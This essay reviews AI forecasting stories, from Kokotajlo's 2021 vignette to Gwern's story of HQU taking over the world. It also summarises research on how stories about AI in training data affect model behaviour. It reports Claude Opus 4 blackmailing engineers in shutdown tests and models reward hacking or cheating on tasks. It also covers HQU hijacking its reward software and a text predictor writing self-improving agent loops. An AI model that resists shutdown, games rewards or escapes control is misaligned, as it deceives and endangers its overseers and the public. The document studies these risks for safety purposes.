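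Kokotajlo also predicted that safety research would produce confusing results. In the story's 2025, researchers set traps in which an AI system could gain by treachery. Some systems press a button marked "kill all humans", but the public is not alarmed, because other researchers can get the same systems to refuse to press it or to argue for almost anything. Collier thought that such results, and arguments over them, were common in the real 2025.

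Several of the correct predictions relied on an incorrect mechanism, so they are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear in the table. Kokotajlo expected companies to create assistants by training language models on games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough. Cicero mastered the game early, but useful assistants came from training on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that his account of how this would happen was "totally wrong".

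In the story's 2026, people also play video games with AI friends who chat about the game. Models can now finish long games. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps, and the newer Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. But Kokotajlo thinks he should have considered the business side, because processing a game's images is expensive and an AI playmate would bring in little extra revenue.

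Kokotajlo's worst errors concerned society. The published story gives propaganda more space than any technical subject. In it, political campaigns train models on what changes readers' opinions, chatbots nudge their users, and by 2026 most people live inside one of four online territories: the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. Conservative Christians build their own email and payment systems. Kokotajlo now thinks he projected the politics of 2021 too far forward. Many technology companies seemed to lean left at the time and to moderate content accordingly, but later some changed sides and others tried to look neutral. He also pointed out that training a chatbot to persuade is technically difficult, because the company would have to measure whether people's opinions had changed and feed this back into training. He remains unsure how large the effect has been, since the people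 who run propaganda networks don't publish their results.

Kokotajlo made a similar mistake about markets in his prediction about chatbots' feelings. He expected companies to start with chatbots that denied having feelings, and users to find this so dull that competition would produce chatbots with grievances and a longing for world peace. Early chatbots did deny having feelings, as he predicted, but not every company kept the denials. Anthropic chose not to train its model Claude to give a flat denial, while OpenAI presents ChatGPT more as a tool. Collier attributed Anthropic's choice to conviction rather than competition, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. But he only thought to ask how chatbots would learn to describe themselves because his story had reached a year in which millions of people talked to them. Prompting such questions is the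 benefit he claims for writing vignettes.

### Where AI has outrun the story

Spicer thought in early 2025 that the story was too cautious about what AI would be able to do, and this became much clearer in 2026. In the story's 2025, researchers who ask AI systems for new ideas about alignment get mostly plausible nonsense, and in its 2026, AI makes no scientific discoveries. In the actual May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

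AI has also started to speed up its own development. In the story, it makes only a small contribution to chip design. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and even the lower end is a larger speedup than any in Kokotajlo's 2026.

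Kokotajlo also underestimated adoption. In the story, hundreds of millions of people regularly use chatbots in 2026, and the real number is above a billion. His prediction about economic growth is harder to judge. He predicted that AI products would not speed up world growth, and he told Collier that this underestimated AI's effect on the economy, but he gave no growth figures. A grader would also have to separate the effect of AI products from that of spending on data centre construction.

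### Weighing the record

The story gives no probabilities for its claims, so nobody can calculate whether Kokotajlo was overconfident or underconfident. A correct claim looks the same in the table whether he thought it 55% or 95% likely. Spicer tried to compensate by also scoring each claim's difficulty, from 1 for common knowledge to 5 for a prediction with no trend to go on. Every claim marked wrong scored at least 3, which suggests that Kokotajlo's errors came from taking risks. But Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

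Not all of the graders were independent, either. Kokotajlo assessed his own work in the interview, and Alexander was helping to write and publicise Kokotajlo's next scenario. Lifland, who also co-wrote that scenario, commented on Spicer's first scores, and Spicer changed several of them afterwards. However, Alexander and Kokotajlo did concede the large failures, and both listed propaganda as a miss.

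It is also unclear whether Kokotajlo showed unusual foresight or just recorded what well-informed people already believed. He has recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the story seemed about right. He answers that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things while few others do, and then to extrapolate in a fairly simple way. That is reasonable, but it makes the story's accuracy good evidence that a small circle understood the direction of AI in 2021 far better than most commentators did, and weaker evidence that Kokotajlo had more foresight than the rest of the circle. Comparing his story with equally specific predictions by others would settle this. Spicer compared him only with Isaac Asimov, who scored 0.82 out of 2 for correctness in an earlier study, against Kokotajlo's 1.43, on predictions made an average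 of 36 years ahead.

### The missing year

The published story ends with people arguing about whether chatbots have feelings. In a note added after the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo said that he had drafted part of 2027, and that AI takes over in this draft. Runaway technological progress would have followed by about 2029. He stopped because he found a takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted feedback on the earlier years first. He disclosed this because readers who thought such AI was more than twenty years away had found his story plausible. He thought they had not noticed that its 2026 AI systems already had weak versions of the abilities needed to automate AI research and take power.

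One reader gave almost no chance to the note's suggestion that machines might surround the Sun with solar collectors within eight years. Another then attacked a published plan for building the collectors out of the planet Mercury, first arguing that it broke the second law of thermodynamics. Kokotajlo and others answered that solar panels and lasers could concentrate the power, though most of it would be wasted. The reader also objected that waste heat would melt the machinery on the planet. This objection held up better, and Kokotajlo called it a good point. He had hoped vignettes would draw specific objections like this, but this one was about the part of the future he had not published.

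The story's good record therefore covers only years in which AI improves at a fairly steady pace and people stay in charge. When Collier asked how much that record should raise her confidence in his later forecasts, Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the later forecasts depend on more technological changes, including AI that takes over AI research.

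Those forecasts appeared in April 2025 as *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote it by the same method, working through one period after another to the end, then scrapping the draft and starting again. By then Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for runaway AI progress from 2027 to 2028. His dates later moved further back, then became earlier again during 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that somewhat below 50%. He also reported that Christiano, whose 2021 story had no dates, now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months.

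## Gwern's takeover story and other fiction of 2022

In March 2022 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen published *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a story about a hard takeoff, in which an AI system goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability within hours, days or weeks. Kokotajlo's history advances a year at a time, while the opening chapters of Gwern's story are titled "1 Second", "1 Minute", "1 Hour", "1 Day" and "1 Week". Gwern wanted to imagine a hard takeoff that relied only on kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers had already documented.

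The prose is full of jargon and jokes, and Gwern linked much of it to research papers. The links now stay hidden until readers reach the end. Gwern hoped that people would first dismiss the jargon as invented, then go back and find real papers behind it.

### How the model comes to act as Clippy

In Gwern's story, a researcher at a fictional company needs error bars for a paper, so he starts another run of an automated search and goes out for the evening. The search begins with random programs, tests them on a huge range of games and tasks, and keeps the ones that earn the most reward. Most runs get nowhere, but this one, called HQU, finds a slightly better design by chance, and the advantage compounds. Gwern lists several possible causes, from one extra line of code to a faulty chip, without choosing between them.

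During the night, HQU suddenly gets much better at a whole class of problems. The company's charts average over so many tasks that the jump looks like a small bump, and nobody is watching them. HQU can now think of itself as an agent in a world, and it works out that its reward is a number computed by other software.

HQU also trains on internet text, including an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue a goal of its own, such as making paperclips. To predict Clippy's next words, HQU has to model Clippy's motives. It notices that its own training looks just like Clippy's and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It then imagines Clippy seizing control of the reward software, and predicts far more reward than it has ever received. Even a tiny chance of so much reward shifts its choices towards what Clippy would do, and HQU treats each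 shift as further evidence that it is Clippy. It eventually takes over the world and kills everyone.

Suppose each of these choices is ten times as likely from Clippy as from a harmless system. The odds that HQU is Clippy start at about 1 to 100,000, and each choice multiplies them by ten, so two choices raise the probability to 0.1% and five raise it to 50%. The reasoning is faulty, because HQU made the choices because it suspected it was Clippy, and a harmless system with the same suspicion might have made them too. But the mistake is self-fulfilling, like the forecasts in Demski's parable, since a system that wrongly believes it is Clippy can do as much damage as Clippy.

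### Readers' objections

In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one reader asked why HQU could not equally conclude from posts about well-behaved AI that it was well-behaved. Others answered that the Clippy page, unlike a friendly story, shows HQU a way to get far more reward. On this reading, training has already made HQU want reward, and HQU takes only the plan from the page. It would not need to believe that it was Clippy, because any system that wanted the highest possible reward could use the same plan. Another reader questioned the story's assumption that training produces a system that values reward itself and calculates how to get the most of it. Training strengthens whatever actions earned reward, which need not have that result.

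A commenter, LGS, complained that many of the story's links did not support the claims attached to them. For example, the story mentions networks that learn to search ahead internally, and cites the game-playing system MuZero, whose designers built in a search procedure. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that MuZero's network learns to predict the results of that search, so it might well learn some searching of its own. LGS answered that the paper gave no evidence that it had. Nostalgebraist's more basic difficulty with the story was that they could not work out how HQU's nested learning processes fitted together, despite having already read many of the papers.

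One critic called the links a "Gish gallop", a debater's trick of making more weak arguments than an opponent has time to answer. A defender pointed out that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments, whereas Gwern's links support the steps of a single one. That is a fair defence of Gwern's honesty, but a chain of plausible steps can still be very unlikely as a whole, and the most important step, in which HQU comes to understand itself as an agent, has the least support. Researchers in the story expected this only of models at least a hundred times larger than the largest in existence. HQU does it through luck, and the finding that makes this believable comes from an invented laboratory.

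Several readers found the ending unconvincing because a machine that had killed everyone would have to keep mines, power stations and factories running with the few robots it already had. Gwern replied that some computers need much less electricity than computers and human civilisation together, and that the machine would have plenty of time to solve the problem. This answers the objection about electricity better than the one about spare parts.

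### Would there have been warnings?

If one lucky training run can produce a model that takes over the world, slightly weaker models should already have tried and failed. The story partly allows for this. After an earlier accident, governments began requiring a month's notice of any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, and HQU stays under the limit. Models have also done strange things before, but the company's staff have stopped worrying because nothing terrible happened.

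The limit is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Grok-2, trained in 2024, used about seven times as many, so developers have gone well past the story's threshold without a takeover. That is evidence against the idea that scale alone is enough for one. It is weaker evidence about HQU, which became dangerous through a lucky design that no limit on computation would prevent.

Real systems showed early warning signs, as the objection predicts. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of a fictional test in which engineers were about to shut it down, and models from many other developers also misbehaved in such tests. Anthropic does not think current models are capable enough for this to be catastrophic. But these signs are easy to remove without removing their cause. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close imitations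 of the test, blackmail fell almost to zero, yet the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than its successors did.

The idea that trouble could start inside a company before it releases a model has become more believable since 2022. In the story, the company gives HQU live internet access during training because this makes the tasks more realistic and has not yet caused a disaster. Anthropic has since published examples of unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use.

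The overnight leap in Gwern's story has become less believable. Misbehaviour has appeared in one model after another over more than a year, and Anthropic has checked for it during training since Claude 4. Today's leading models also start by learning to predict text, whereas the story's AI starts as a random program in a search that has to reinvent neural networks.

### Stories in the training data

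One reader worried that future models would train on Gwern's story, and asked whether Gwern could block web crawlers from it. Another suggested filling the internet with stories about friendly AI. A member called iceman posted a comment apparently addressed to future language models, assuring them that they were more likely to be CelestAI than Clippy. CelestAI is a character who satisfies human values "through friendship and ponies". Researchers have since tested whether training on stories like Gwern's could affect how models behave, and whether stories about friendly AI could help.

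Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then use examples and rewards to turn it into a helpful assistant (post-training). The worry is that the model learns during pretraining how AI systems usually behave, and that the assistant then behaves that way. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, urged laboratories to test this and to act quickly if it proved true. Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

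Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled experiment, described in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). The training data differed only in its text about AI. For two of the models, they added artificial documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each giving an AI assistant a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asked whether the assistant would make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

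| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices on questions the added documents covered | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI therefore led these models to make worse choices, and adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The 9% overstates the benefit, because the model had read thousands of documents about each of those situations. The 6% is better evidence, because no added document matched those questions. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made no difference on those questions.

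The benefit persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned well. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, all far weaker than the leading systems, and did not use the reinforcement learning that now makes up much of post-training.

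OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) filled some of these gaps. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from the earlier experiment, then trained the copies to reason, without any safety training. On the original questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than before. In more realistic conversations, the two did about equally well, and no worse than a model that had seen neither set. When the models had to act on their own, for instance on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggested that both kinds of document might help by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

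Anthropic had better results with stories written for its own model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude blackmailed people in tests because its safety training had covered little except chat. On their account, Claude treated the prompt in an unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

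They then generated stories about AI that behaves admirably, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations and none specifically about blackmail. Misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 when they added about 12,000 of these stories to documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. A large mixture of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning.

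This does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Stories were also a less efficient remedy than conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three similar tests, while the 12,000 stories came to about 30 million tokens.

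Post-training can also hide the effects of what a model has read without erasing them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as habitually cheating to earn high scores without doing what users want, but that contained no demonstrations. Cheating in their largest model rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents describing an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects, such as deception. But in a further experiment, models that had read about a cheating Claude were first trained in a way that left them with very little tendency to pursue reward, then trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. They then pursued reward much more than the other models did.

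Good examples have not protected models in that kind of situation either. Models that learn to cheat on tasks sometimes misbehave more generally afterward. Tice and colleagues found that their good documents did not stop misbehavior from spreading in a similar way after narrow bad training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same failure for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tasks as compatible with being aligned.

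Stories can influence a model even if they contain no AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% without those 100 stories, and in none in which the user stayed polite. Models copied characters who resembled them more than characters who didn't, so helpful assistants copied helpful people. HQU also identifies with Clippy because of a resemblance, but it does so by reasoning about its own situation, which none of these experiments tested.

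People told Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, that publishing *AI 2027* might bring about what it described. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that post-training matters more than pretraining, that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies could leave such stories out of their training data. The experiments support the point about single stories. Tice and colleagues needed about five billion tokens of bad examples to get a modest effect. The 100 stories that changed GPT-4.1 were part of a small set used late in training, when the developer chooses the texts.

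### A model that wants nothing

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, which a member called Veedrac posted soon afterwards, describes a model without the desire for reward that makes HQU dangerous. "You" have built an excellent text predictor that has no goals, no memory between answers and no awareness of being a particular machine. When you ask for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. When you ask for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

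You decline to run the program. Veedrac thinks it might well have crashed or placed a few irritating orders, but also describes how it could have grown into a network of programs that improved one another and pursued paperclips without limit. The model wrote the program because it was trained to give good answers, and an agent is a good answer to many requests, not because it wanted to become an agent. A lack of goals therefore doesn't guarantee that an oracle, which only answers questions, is safe, because its answers may be dangerous.

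In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac explained that agency is a way to use power, not its source. Veedrac gave the example of a dog, which is an agent but not dangerous, and said a very good plan is dangerous whoever carries it out. One critic said the post read "more like a story than an argument" and separated planning from acting too neatly, since anyone carrying out a plan has to keep thinking. Another reader objected that many highly optimised outputs are harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac agreed, but said this was only because such a question leaves so little room for unexpected answers.

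Another commenter joked that bored programmers were already connecting GPT-3 to their computers' command lines. People now deliberately run language models in such loops, which are the bureaucracies Kokotajlo described, and companies sell them as agents. This confirms the post's more modest claim, that a text predictor becomes an agent as soon as someone runs its answers in a loop. The other claim requires the loop to improve itself without anyone's help. Veedrac describes how this might happen but doesn't show that it is likely.

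### Unfair offers in *planecrash*

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and a co-author who uses the name lintamande were writing *planecrash*, a very long online serial. Its hero, Keltham, comes from a civilisation that teaches decision theory to children. He dies in a plane crash, wakes up in a fantasy world and starts giving lessons, including one on what to do when someone offers you less than your fair share.

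Suppose you and another person can divide 10 coins if you agree on a split, and get nothing if you don't. You think 5 each is fair, and the other person offers you 4. Accepting is better than getting nothing, but if people know you always accept, they will offer you even less. Always refusing offers below 5 removes their reason to offer less, but it ruins every deal with someone who honestly disagrees about what is fair.

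Keltham would accept the unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. The proposer would keep 6, so if you accept with probability p, they expect 6p, which is less than 5 as long as p is below 5/6, or about 83%. In general, you accept an unfair offer of x with a probability just under 5/(10 − x), which is 5/9 for an offer of 1. A greedy proposer does best by offering 5, while an honest one who believes a 6–4 split is fair still gets a deal about five times out of six. However, your expected share of the 6–4 split falls from 4 to about 3.3.

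The rule works only if the proposer can predict that you will follow it. Once the offer is made, accepting always gets you more than rejecting, so you have to judge the rule as a policy rather than one decision at a time. Yudkowsky had described the same idea on LessWrong in 2013, in "Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation".

Using the rule also requires knowing what is fair, which is much harder when the two sides contribute different things or have different alternatives. In 2022 a member called Diffractor proposed a way to calculate a fair division in such cases, the ROSE value, in "Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost: Introducing the ROSE Value". It is designed so that nobody gains by making threats. The ROSE value could supply the fair split that Keltham's rule needs, and the rule would then determine how often to accept anything less.
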